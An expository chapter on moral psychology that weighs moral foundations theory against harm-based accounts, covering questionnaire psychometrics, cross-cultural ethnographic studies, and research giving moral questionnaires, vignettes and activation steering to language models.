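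*Moral Pluralism* mentions an experiment in which Tracy and colleagues gave people ginger, a remedy for nausea, and found that it affected their judgements of purity violations in particular. Because the researchers changed the feeling instead of just measuring it, this is better evidence that disgust plays a causal role than any correlation would be. However, settling the stomach might make an impure act seem less wrong directly, or it might do so by making the act seem less harmful. The publications of the Kurt Gray Lab include an "affective harm account", which is meant to reconcile disgust with dyadic morality, so a harm theorist can accept the ginger result. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the experiment, asking about harm as well as wrongness, and including some acts that participants already accept are harmless.

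## Questionnaires and cross-cultural records

Experiments on harmless wrongs use only a handful of stories, and their results can depend on which stories are chosen. Researchers use questionnaires to ask people about moral considerations in general, and some data sets include hundreds of thousands of respondents. Ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies, cover places that survey companies rarely reach. Both kinds of record suggest that people have several moral concerns, but neither directly shows how someone thinks while making a moral judgement.

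### Thirty items and five scores

The standard form of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the second, they rate their agreement with statements, again from 0 to 5. The table paraphrases one item from each part for each foundation and gives the average score of politically moderate Americans.

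| Foundation | Is it relevant whether someone… | Do you agree that… | Moderates' average (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | suffered emotionally? | hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do? | 20.2 |
| Fairness | was denied his or her rights? | justice is a society's most important requirement? | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | betrayed his or her group? | you are proud of your country's history? | 16.0 |
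| Authority | showed a lack of respect for authority? | a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with? | 16.5 |
| Purity | did something disgusting? | chastity is a valuable virtue? | 12.6 |

The score for each foundation is the sum of the answers to its six items. Someone who answers the loyalty items with 4, 3, 4, 5, 2 and 3 scores 21, five points above the average for political moderates. Two further items don't count towards any score. One of them, about whether someone being good at maths matters to right and wrong, is used to identify people who aren't paying attention.

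One purity item comes close to stating the pluralist's case: "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." Agreeing with it is weaker evidence than condemning a particular act, because respondents may have no act in mind or may be thinking of one they consider harmful.

The scores correlate with other measures in the ways one would expect. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier findings that people who score high on care also score high on empathy, and that purity scores rise with religious attendance and sensitivity to disgust. Most of these comparisons are between self-reports. The scores' ecological validity, the degree to which they predict behaviour in realistic settings, is more doubtful. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior in Everyday Life?* reports three studies, two using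 the MFQ and one using a similar questionnaire for morality as cooperation, and finds that general moral values predict everyday moral behaviour poorly.

### How well five factors fit

Adding up six answers makes sense only if they reflect the same concern. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that would explain why some answers rise and fall together.

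Suppose a questionnaire has two items about care and two about loyalty, each answer has a correlation of 0.8 with its own factor (its "loading"), and the two factors have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. The two care items should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so should the two loyalty items. A care item and a loyalty item should correlate at only 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.16. A single factor can't reproduce this pattern. If it loads equally on all four items, it predicts the same correlation for every pair. The best-fitting value is 0.32, which is too low for two items about the same topic and too high for a care item and a loyalty item.

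Real data never match a model exactly, so researchers report how closely the model fits. A common measure, the comparative fit index, is near 1 when a model accounts for the correlations well, and researchers usually look for a value of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

In 2011, Graham and colleagues found that a five-factor model of the MFQ fitted better than a single-factor model or a two-factor model that separated the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) from the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). Researchers in several other countries have found the same. But this comparison gives the five-factor model only modest support, and Atari and colleagues, who include two of the theory's founders, concede that its fit was substantially below the conventional thresholds in all of these studies. Items within a foundation also often correlate weakly with each other, particularly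 outside the West.

Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested earlier models of the same questionnaire, found that none fitted adequately, and proposed one with seven factors. Care and fairness remain, but loyalty is split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity is split into purity and sanctity, and authority is narrowed to a concern with hierarchy. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, greatly improved the fit in data from 464,229 people by accounting for whether people were rating relevance or agreement. Some of the misfit therefore comes from the form of the questions rather than from morality. This helps the case for the five foundations, but it also means that some of the pattern in people's answers reflects how they use a rating scale.

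### Whether a score means the same thing everywhere

Suppose people in two countries value loyalty equally, but the second country has recently emerged from a dictatorship. Its citizens will probably be less inclined to say they are proud of its history. Psychologists describe each answer as a starting point plus a slope multiplied by the underlying concern. If answers follow 1 + 0.8 × loyalty in the first country and 0 + 0.8 × loyalty in the second, two people who both have a loyalty of 3 will answer 3.4 and 2.4. A researcher comparing averages would report a difference in loyalty that doesn't exist.

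A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups. *Configural* invariance means that the same items cluster together in each group. *Metric* invariance means that the slopes also match, and *scalar* invariance means that the starting points match too. Comparing average scores requires all three. In the example, the slopes match but the starting points differ.

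The original MFQ does badly here. A comparison of Iran and the United States failed at every level. The lecture notes *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* report that Iurino and Saucier could not recover the five factors across 27 countries, and that attempts to establish scalar invariance have failed. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the five-factor structure held in both Western and non-Western samples, but a matching structure isn't enough to justify comparing averages. A 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, concludes that evidence for the questionnaire's structure outside Western cultures is limited.

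Perhaps this shouldn't surprise anyone, since the people whose answers shaped the items were visitors to the researchers' own website, and 87 per cent of them were White. Nor does the problem arise only between countries. Davis and colleagues found that the purity items work differently for religious and non-religious people. (Researchers who give the questionnaire to language models, which nobody had in mind when writing it, face the same difficulty in a more severe form.)

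### Liberals and conservatives

The best-known finding from the MFQ is that American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers have replicated this pattern many times, but its meaning is less clear. The claim that conservatives put more weight on purity also requires scalar invariance between conservatives and liberals. If conservatives are more often religious, and religious people respond to the purity items differently, some of the gap may come from the items rather than from a difference in the weight each group puts on purity.

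Responses also depend partly on whom respondents have in mind. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group* reports two studies that specified the group an item was about. Conservatives endorsed care more strongly than liberals did when the target was conservative. But they also endorsed the binding foundations more strongly when the target was moderate, which suggests a real difference in values as well as partisanship.

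The difference between liberals and conservatives is smaller than people suppose. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, participants filled in the questionnaire as a typical liberal or conservative would. They got the direction of every difference right but exaggerated its size. The difference is smaller still when people judge concrete cases. When British and American respondents compared specific violations, those at opposite ends of the political spectrum put them in much the same order of severity, though they disagreed far more over the MFQ's general items. People may differ more in how they understand their own morality than in what they condemn.

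### Why fairness became two foundations

None of the MFQ's fairness items is about whether people should get what they have earned. One is the statement that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who thinks hard workers deserve more could therefore care a great deal about fairness and still get an ordinary score.

Atari and colleagues agreed with the critics that the theory had neglected both equality and merit, and replaced fairness with two foundations, equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). The distinction follows Rai and Fiske, whose relational theory already treated the two as separate motives.

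The new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, began as 116 statements. After three rounds of testing in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, 50 remained, and the researchers gave these to 3,902 people in 19 further countries, including Argentina, Japan, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. A survey company selected about 205 people in each country to balance age, gender and political orientation. A last study added Canada, which brought the total to 25 populations. The final version no longer includes the relevance questions. It has six statements per foundation, and respondents rate how well each describes them, from 1 to 5.

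The table's third column gives the share of item starting points that differed between the 19 countries. The researchers treated up to 25 per cent as acceptable. The last column shows how much further right people placed themselves on a ten-point scale for each extra point on a foundation, when the other five scores were equal. A minus sign means further left.

| Foundation | A typical statement, paraphrased | Starting points that differed (%) | Shift to the right |
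|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Everyone should try to comfort people in difficulty. | 5.3 | −0.25 |
| Equality | Society would have fewer problems if incomes were the same. | 21.9 | −0.57 |
| Proportionality | Harder workers should end up with more money. | 11.4 | 0.30 |
| Loyalty | Children should learn loyalty to their country. | 24.6 | 0.24 |
| Authority | Obedience to parents is an important virtue. | 16.7 | 0.55 |
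| Purity | Chastity is an important virtue. | 39.5 | 0.13 |

The case for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality is strong. The two are associated with opposite political leanings, and their average correlation was only 0.21. The correlation ranged from roughly zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so in some places a person's view of equality barely predicts their view of merit.

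Purity was again a problem, as it varied most with a country's cultural distance from the United States and was the only foundation to fail the test for comparing countries. The most erratic item was the statement that people should treat the body like a temple. Loyalty passed the test by less than half a percentage point.

Fit also improved, though the headline figure overstates it. The comparative fit index was 0.979 for a flexible model that pooled all 19 countries and allowed every item to load on every factor. The researchers had also chosen the final 36 items partly by how well they performed in the same data. When they tested the six-factor structure across the separate countries, the index was 0.896, just below the more lenient of the usual cut-offs.

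The loadings also suggest that the equality, loyalty and purity factors could reasonably be called income equality, patriotism and sexual restraint. Four of the six equality items are about money or income, and the three with the highest loadings, all above 0.8, are close to paraphrases of one another. On loyalty, the three items about one's country load at 0.70 or more, while an item about loyalty within a sports team loads at 0.10. Purity depends mainly on the items about chastity and virginity, which load at 0.84 and 0.79, while the item about the body as a temple loads at 0.21. Someone who cleans a bathroom with their own flag offends against patriotism, but it's hard to see how a respondent's view of virginity would predict their judgement of that act.

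Atari and colleagues also examined how the foundations are related to one another. In the American data they fall into two groups, with care and equality in one and the rest in the other. In 16 of the 19 countries all six formed a single group, and Peru's two groups were different from the American ones. The division into individualizing and binding foundations may therefore be local. Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 countries, and care had the strongest links in none. But the care items measure compassion for people who suffer, and someone with little compassion can still see a victim in everything they condemn. This weakens any argument a foundation theorist might make from the result against harm as the centre of morality.

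### Disagreement about who is vulnerable

Dyadic morality needs its own explanation of the political pattern, and Womick and colleagues published one in 2026. They propose that liberals and conservatives share a concern with protecting victims but differ in their beliefs about who is easily victimised, which they call assumptions of vulnerability. The evidence comes from 12 studies, including surveys and experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, according to a news release from the University at Buffalo (2026), where one of the researchers works.

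The targets fell into four clusters, which the researchers call the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tended to divide the world into groups that are very vulnerable and groups that aren't, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more evenly spread between individuals. On this account, a dispute about policing is partly about whether police officers can be victims as easily as the people they arrest.

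Assumptions of vulnerability predicted moral judgements, implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the moral foundations did. The comparison may be unfair to the foundations, because specific questions generally predict specific answers better than broad ones do. A question about the environment's vulnerability is much more closely related to a judgement about pollution than a question about chastity or obedience is. A fair test would need equally specific foundation items.

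The experiments matter more. Womick and colleagues found that changing people's assumptions about vulnerability changed their moral evaluations. But, like the experiment with invented verbs, this leaves open whether condemnation requires a victim.

In a preliminary study relevant to the household robot, people who saw the American flag as highly vulnerable also granted it higher moral status, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. Some listeners may therefore see the flag itself as the victim. This would help the harm account explain their reaction, but it again raises the complaint that the account stretches the meaning of "harm".

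### Sixty societies, then 256

The evidence for morality as cooperation comes mostly from anthropologists' writings. Curry and colleagues (2019) chose 60 societies from six regions of the world in the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The World Economic Forum (2019) reports that they used over 600 sources. The researchers coded the texts by hand for the theory's seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and recorded the moral valence of each, meaning whether people in that society considered it good or bad.

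The theory predicts that the valence will be positive everywhere, so one society that despised bravery or thought it shameful to repay a favour would have been a counterexample. *Trust and Cooperation* reports that the descriptions were positive with almost no exceptions.

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used software to search the same archive for words from a dictionary associated with each of the seven values, this time for 256 societies. Most of the seven values appeared in most societies, in every cultural region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. These results also agreed with the earlier hand coding.

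The larger study improves the coverage more than the test. A word count can show that ethnographers wrote about bravery, but reading the texts is a more precise way to find out what people thought of it. Agreement between the two methods suggests that the dictionary works, but it can't correct for faults in the archive, which both methods rely on. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists several faults that affect studies of this kind, including systematic gaps, unrepresentative selections of societies and outdated coding schemes. If an ethnographer never mentions property rights, the society may have had none, or the ethnographer may have been interested in something else.

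Neither study could have found an eighth value, because the researchers searched only for the seven in the theory. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that the theory neglects disgust, and a search for signs of cooperation won't reveal how often people moralise disgusting acts. One way to avoid this problem is to start with the records and derive the categories from them. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* does this with lists of behaviour that traditional societies expected the gods to punish. These lists are biased towards whatever people thought concerned the gods, but modern psychologists did not choose the entries.

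### From clusters of answers to mechanisms

Factor analysis works on differences between people. If everybody condemned cruelty to exactly the same degree, answers about cruelty would not vary and could not form a factor, even if the mind had a mechanism devoted solely to judging cruelty. Factors can also appear without separate mechanisms behind them. In a survey of sports fans, the items about football would form one factor and the items about cricket another, but the explanation would be family, friends and nationality rather than separate brain mechanisms for enjoying each sport.

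A harm theorist can say the same about loyalty and purity, arguing that people learn beliefs about what is vulnerable from those around them and that these beliefs cluster. For example, Womick and colleagues found four clusters of targets and attribute them all to one harm-based moral mind.

The number of factors also depends on what the researchers ask. Atari and colleagues wrote their 116 statements to measure six foundations they had already chosen, so a factor for ownership had little chance of appearing. Zakharin and Bates found seven factors in a questionnaire written to measure five.

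A good fit rules out the possibility that people differ only in how moralistic they are in general, since one factor would then have been enough. The MFQ-2 is therefore decent evidence that people hold several distinguishable moral values, which Gray's group has never denied. The lecture slides *Moral Foundations Theory Reprise* count the MFQ-2's factor analysis as support for pluralism, but ask whether any evidence for foundations would remain if the intuitionist part of the theory were false. The question is fair, because the theory describes quick intuitions, whereas a questionnaire collects answers that people have had time to consider.

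To show that two moral concerns have separate mechanisms, an experimenter would have to change one set of judgements without changing the other, as Tracy and colleagues tried to do with ginger.

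## Moral tests given to language models

Experimenters can alter a language model's inner workings far more precisely than a person's, which makes models an attractive place to look for separate moral concerns. Most researchers have begun with a simpler method, giving models the questionnaires and stories that psychologists wrote for people.

### The first wave

In 2023 Abdulhai and colleagues gave the MFQ to the large language models GPT-3 and PaLM. According to Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), they wanted to find out whether the models' moral foundations stayed consistent across contexts and how they compared with those of people from different cultures. Gabriel Simmons found that models could imitate the moral foundations of American liberals or conservatives, depending on the political identity in the prompt. A model's score on a foundation such as loyalty may therefore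 reflect the prompt as much as the model.

To compare general principles with judgements of cases, Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the MFQ and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenes that each break one foundation. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that Nunes and colleagues found significant inconsistencies between the two tests. A model could endorse loyalty in general and then rate a disloyal act as trivial. Nunes and colleagues asked in their title whether such models are "moral hypocrites", but the gap isn't unique to machines, since liberals and conservatives also differ more on the MFQ's general items than on particular violations.

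MoralBench, which Ji and colleagues published in 2024, combines the same two tests into a benchmark and measures how far a model's answers deviate from people's. This is a reasonable measure of how closely a model resembles people. If it is used to measure morality, though, a model oddly scores well for sharing the average respondent's view of chastity, whatever that view is.

### How wrong models find small offences

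In November 2025 Kirgis published a larger comparison with people, using 21 models. Six are from OpenAI (from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.5 and o3-mini), four from Anthropic (up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet), four from Google (up to Gemini 2.5 Pro), three from Meta, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. The human ratings come from a nationally representative sample of Americans in a 2015 paper by Clifford and colleagues.

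The models rated 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Besides the five foundations, the vignettes cover liberty, such as a man telling his fiancée she has to switch to his political party, and mere social norms, such as someone refusing to replace an old rotary phone. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Kirgis instead weighted each possible answer by the probability the model gave it. A model that gave a probability of 0.6 to "3", 0.3 to "4" and 0.1 to "2" would score 3.2.

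Models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests, but did not test, that this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for. For example, the employee who jokes about his company's bad year may well be telling the truth.

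This looks like the profile of an American liberal, whereas *AI Psychometrics* had found a rather conservative one a year earlier. That study used the questionnaire instead of vignettes, and it included older models such as BERT, which fill in missing words and don't hold conversations. Either difference could explain the different results.

In Kirgis's view, the most significant finding is that models move further from the human baseline as they become larger and more capable. The evidence is a plot made by principal component analysis, which reduces many scores to the few dimensions along which the models differ most. On this plot, the newer and more capable models of almost every company lie further from the human respondents, towards less concern for loyalty and authority and more for care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI lie closer to the human respondents.

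The trend is plausible, but a plot of 21 points is weak evidence for it. Each company contributes between two and six models, and its newer models differ from its older ones in training as well as capability. A two-dimensional plot also leaves out some of the distance between points. "Further from people" here means further from the average American in one survey, and the same models might have appeared to be getting closer if the baseline had been liberals.

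*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites Abdulhai and colleagues for the opposite finding in older models, that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. Both findings could be right if early gains in capability helped models to answer sensibly at all, and later training then pushed the answers in a particular direction. Nobody can tell from these two studies whether this happened, since they used different models and tests.

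Kirgis also checked which foundations' scores correlate across models. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another, as moral foundations theory predicts. The theory also groups care with fairness, but these two did not correlate strongly. Care correlated strongly with both purity and authority, which Kirgis attributes to companies' efforts to prevent toxic output of any kind. It could also be that some models give high ratings more readily, or that models that readily classify acts as harmful also classify impure and disobedient acts that way. The vignettes can't separate these explanations because the models rate only how wrong each act is.

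### The same questionnaire in eight languages

Aksoy used the newer questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to test whether models carry the moral views of English speakers into other languages. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. Each answered all 36 items 100 times in each of eight languages. To prevent refusals, Aksoy instructed the models not to apologise or use words such as "cannot" or "however". The data are therefore complete, but some answers may come from models that would otherwise have declined to describe themselves.

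Aksoy grouped English, French, Spanish and Russian as Western languages and compared them with Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 5, for two of the six foundations.

| Model | Care, Western languages | Care, other languages | Authority, Western languages | Authority, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.70 | 4.07 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
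| Mistral NeMo | 3.97 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.04 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 2.75 |

Differences in how the models use the rating scale in each language would explain these results at least as well as cultural bias, which is Aksoy's interpretation. Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo scored higher in the Western languages on all six foundations, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did on five. If a model agrees more readily with every statement in one language than in another, the most likely reason is that it uses the scale differently, much as people in two countries can give different answers while valuing loyalty equally. The languages are also a poor stand-in for cultures, since Spanish is spoken in both Peru and Argentina, and Russian is an unusual choice for the Western group.

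Aksoy concludes that the models do not apply English norms everywhere, because scores vary with both the language and the model. But the follow-up tests found only small differences between English and the other languages except Spanish, which is what one would expect if English norms did carry over.

Comparing models with speakers of each language is more useful. Aksoy did this with 100 human respondents for each of six languages, taken from Atari and colleagues' data. When the languages were pooled, GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty and authority, nor did GPT-3.5-Turbo on loyalty and proportionality, or Llama 3.1 on care. Mistral NeMo differed on all six foundations. The models deviated most from people in Arabic and Japanese, so a model that changes its answers with the language isn't necessarily giving answers closer to those of the people who speak it.

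The statistical tests also deserve some caution. A hundred runs of one model measure how much its answers vary at random, not how much a hundred people would differ. A researcher can also make almost any difference statistically significant by running the model more often.

### Rephrased items and reversed options

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores of this kind are meaningful. The researchers gave the original MFQ, and separate tests of sexism and racism, to 17 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, four sizes of Gemma 3, three Llama models (3.1 and 3.3), two Mistral models, four sizes of Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 4B, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments. Each model answered every item separately, in five runs.

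The first requirement is reliability, meaning that a model should give the same answer when nothing important has changed. Jung and colleagues changed the tests in three ways. They rephrased each item without altering its meaning, so that "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "Taking a human life is always morally wrong." They also reversed the order of the answer options, and they ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". The table shows the percentage of MFQ answers that stayed exactly the same.

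| Change | Least consistent model | Average of the 17 models | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased item | 41 (Gemma 3 12B) | 63 | 85 (Centaur) |
| Reversed options | 40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58 | 72 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Question mark for colon | 61 (Gemma 3 1B) | 88 | 97 (three models) |

Jung and colleagues also gave both versions to 144 Americans, and on the MFQ no model was unusually inconsistent compared with them. The models' figures for rephrasing look poor on their own, but people evidently also change many of their answers when the wording changes.

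Reversing the options has a larger effect. The average model changed 42 per cent of its answers, or about 13 of the 30 items, although the meaning was identical. Earlier research suggests that reversal has little or no effect on people, but Jung and colleagues did not test this on their own participants. The measure is also strict, because a move from "moderately agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as a move from one end of the scale to the other. A foundation score averages six items, so it should be steadier than any one of them.

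More capable models weren't reliably more consistent. When a question mark replaced the colon, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 67 per cent of its MFQ answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 71 per cent. Some of these changes may be random, since the models ran at their default settings, which make the output vary from run to run.

### Questionnaire scores and moral advice

A reliable score might still not predict the advice a model gives, so Jung and colleagues tested ecological validity. They asked the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas and checked whether those that scored high on a foundation also gave advice in line with it. The care, fairness and loyalty dilemmas came from an existing collection, *DailyDilemmas*. For authority and purity, they used GPT-4o to condense posts from Reddit advice forums, and one of the researchers then removed unsuitable ones. In one authority dilemma, Julia wonders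 whether to tell her colleagues about an event from which her boss has deliberately excluded them, and advice to keep quiet counts in favour of authority.

GPT-4o also classified the advice. Its classifications matched the researchers' for 88 of the 100 answers they checked by hand. The researchers excluded Centaur because it did not follow the instructions well enough, which left 16 models.

| Foundation | Number of dilemmas | Advice in line with the foundation, lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
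|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 44 | 64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 59 | 71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 32 | 46 |
| Authority | 60 | 23 | 34 |
| Purity | 44 | 39 | 57 |

For each foundation, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by MFQ score and by advice, then correlated the two rankings. All five correlations were negative or weakly positive. A developer who chose the model with the highest care score would have no good reason to expect more caring advice from it.

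That practical conclusion seems safe, but it doesn't follow that MFQ scores have nothing to do with what models do. The models gave rather similar advice. On authority, the highest and lowest were only 11 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation between runs of a single model was as much as 5 points. When models differ this little, their ranking is partly noise, so no questionnaire could predict it well.

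Some of the dilemmas are also doubtful measures of their intended foundation. In one, the choice is whether to report a colleague's poor performance to the manager. Reporting him is scored as the loyal choice, though many people would say the opposite. In another, John's dog has badly bitten a neighbour's child, and advice to spare the dog counts against care, even though the dog can suffer too. In a purity dilemma, a family friend refuses to wash. Advice to tell her about it counts in favour of purity, but someone could give it out of consideration for the people who have to sit near her.

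It is unclear whether models' test scores predict their behaviour less well than people's do. Jung and colleagues contrast their results with human studies in which test scores do predict behaviour, but the studies they cite concern sexism and racism. People's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire predict their everyday moral behaviour poorly.

The results for sexism and racism are worse than those for morality. Jung and colleagues compared a sexism questionnaire with the wording of reference letters for men and women, and a racism questionnaire with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white people moving to a new city. The correlations ranged from weakly to strongly negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more biased way. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in an economic opportunity index between the neighbourhoods recommended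 to white and to Black users grew from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest. Jung and colleagues suspect that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers caution learned in training, while a request for a letter does not. Few MFQ items are that sensitive, and the correlations for morality were not as bad.

The models' scores on different questionnaires were related roughly as people's are. Models that scored higher on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (a correlation of 0.43), and models that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With 17 models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. Even if they are real, they only link one set of questionnaire answers to another, and a model could learn such a pattern from text about people's attitudes.

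### Reading a concept from a model's activations

Yu and colleagues, whose study first appeared in January 2026, examined what happens inside a model before it answers, rather than its questionnaire answers or advice. They studied a base and an instruction-tuned version of each of seven models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen 2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral 7B. These models, too, came out before 2026.

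Yu and colleagues collected about 200 vignettes for each moral foundation and about 200 more about mere social norms. They started from a set by Clifford and colleagues, had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style, and asked human experts to check them. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction for care, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of the care vignettes and subtracted the average for a contrast group, such as the social norm vignettes.

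For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for the care vignettes and (1, 1) for the social norm vignettes. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to a length of one. A new sentence with activations (2.5, 4) then has a care score of 2.5, and the second activation doesn't affect the score.

Yu and colleagues tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to score higher on the matching direction than posts without moral content. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on training the models to give acceptable answers. Later training had different effects across models, for instance making care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B.

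Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, which is generous. If one picks a post about authority and a post with no moral content at random, the authority post has the higher score about 61 per cent of the time in the typical base model. For loyalty the figure is 56 per cent, and chance is 50. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The directions clearly pick up a real difference, but Reddit posts are messier than vignettes, and the scores of the two groups overlap a great deal.

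### Steering

To test whether the directions affect moral judgements or merely accompany them, Yu and colleagues used steering, which meant adding a multiple of each direction to the model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2. The added vector was at most 20 per cent of the normal size of the activations at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, a positive multiple raised the score for that foundation and a negative multiple lowered it, with a nearly linear effect. Both exceptions were in the instruction-trained Qwen3 model. Accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

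The researchers changed the activations and the answers changed as a result, which is much better evidence than a correlation. But the figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds, because they tried every layer and reported the one that responded best. The effects also varied in size. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the same push moved the care score almost six times as far as the authority score.

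Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many narrower features. Some of the features related to care responded to descriptions of physical suffering, and others to emotional distress. In 17 of 20 combinations, pushing along the ten features closest to a foundation had a larger effect than pushing along the foundation's own direction. GPT-5.1 first interpreted each feature, and some labels are strained even after people checked them. One "fairness" feature responds to discussions of the strength of scientific evidence, and one "authority" feature responds to job titles containing the word "assistant".

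The most important question for the dispute about separate mechanisms is whether steering one foundation also changes the others. The 68 successes concern only the foundation that the researchers were steering. If steering towards purity raised the scores for loyalty and care as much as the score for purity, it would still count as a success, but it would suggest a single underlying concern.

### Five foundations, three groups or one sense of harm

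Yu and colleagues conclude that their findings support pluralism over an account based on harm alone, but their own comparison of the foundations complicates this. Loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, contrary to the usual grouping, and purity stood apart from the rest in 12. The result looks more like three groups than five foundations, with care in one, purity in another, and fairness, loyalty and authority in the third. Yu and colleagues say that this geometry should not be read as a direct test of the theory as an account of human morality.

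Finding three groups rather than one would still show that a model can tell kinds of wrong apart, but not that it judges them by different standards. Stories about drowning and burning would also produce separate directions, because water and fire are different topics, even though both kinds of story are about harm. Purity and authority vignettes differ in topic too, since purity vignettes mention sex and bodies while authority vignettes mention bosses and fathers.

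The method could hide a shared sense of harm. If every moral vignette activates both a general sense of harm and something specific to its topic, subtracting the average for the other foundations cancels much of the general part and leaves mainly the topic. Subtracting the social norm vignettes keeps the general part but leaves it mixed into all five directions. Yu and colleagues constructed directions for the five foundations and for social norms, but not for perceived harm, and they list the relation to dyadic morality as an open question.

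The directions probably don't just track unpleasant language, because the moral vignettes were not consistently more negative in tone than the social norm vignettes. The position of care is also weak evidence against a single axis, since one might expect the foundation most concerned with suffering to sit at the centre of the others, and care mostly sits apart from them. But the care violations in these vignettes are things like mocking a stranger, which is much narrower than what Gray's group means by harm.

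### What a harm-based test would measure

To test models using dyadic morality, researchers would ask them the separate questions about harm, victim and intention that Gray's group asks people. They would then check whether a model's answers predict how wrong it rates acts of disloyalty and impurity as well as cruelty. Kirgis, Aksoy, and Jung and colleagues did not ask models to rate harm separately from wrongness, so their results can't show whether harm ratings would predict a model's verdicts better than the foundations do.

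Some of this testing is easier with models than with people. An experimenter can ask about harm in one conversation and wrongness in another, so that the first answer can't influence the second. She can also present hundreds of versions of a story that differ in a single detail. In the household robot case, the owner might or might not know that the rag is a flag, the flag might come from a shop or a soldier's coffin, and the story might or might not mention a widow who later finds out.

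The same experimenter could then look for a direction inside the model that represents harm, using only ordinary injuries and comparing severe ones with trivial ones. She would remove that direction while the model judged other acts.

| Result of removing the harm direction | What it would suggest about the model |
|---|---|
| The model condemns cruelty less, but disloyalty and impurity as much as before. | It judges these wrongs by something other than harm. |
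| It condemns every kind of wrong less, and its other answers do not change. | Its moral judgements share a sense of harm. |
| It condemns every kind of wrong less, and rates ugly or foolish things less harshly too. | The direction represents badness in general. |

The third result would be easy to mistake for the second, so a careful test would need to include acts that are unpleasant or stupid but not wrong, such as spitting in one's own soup.

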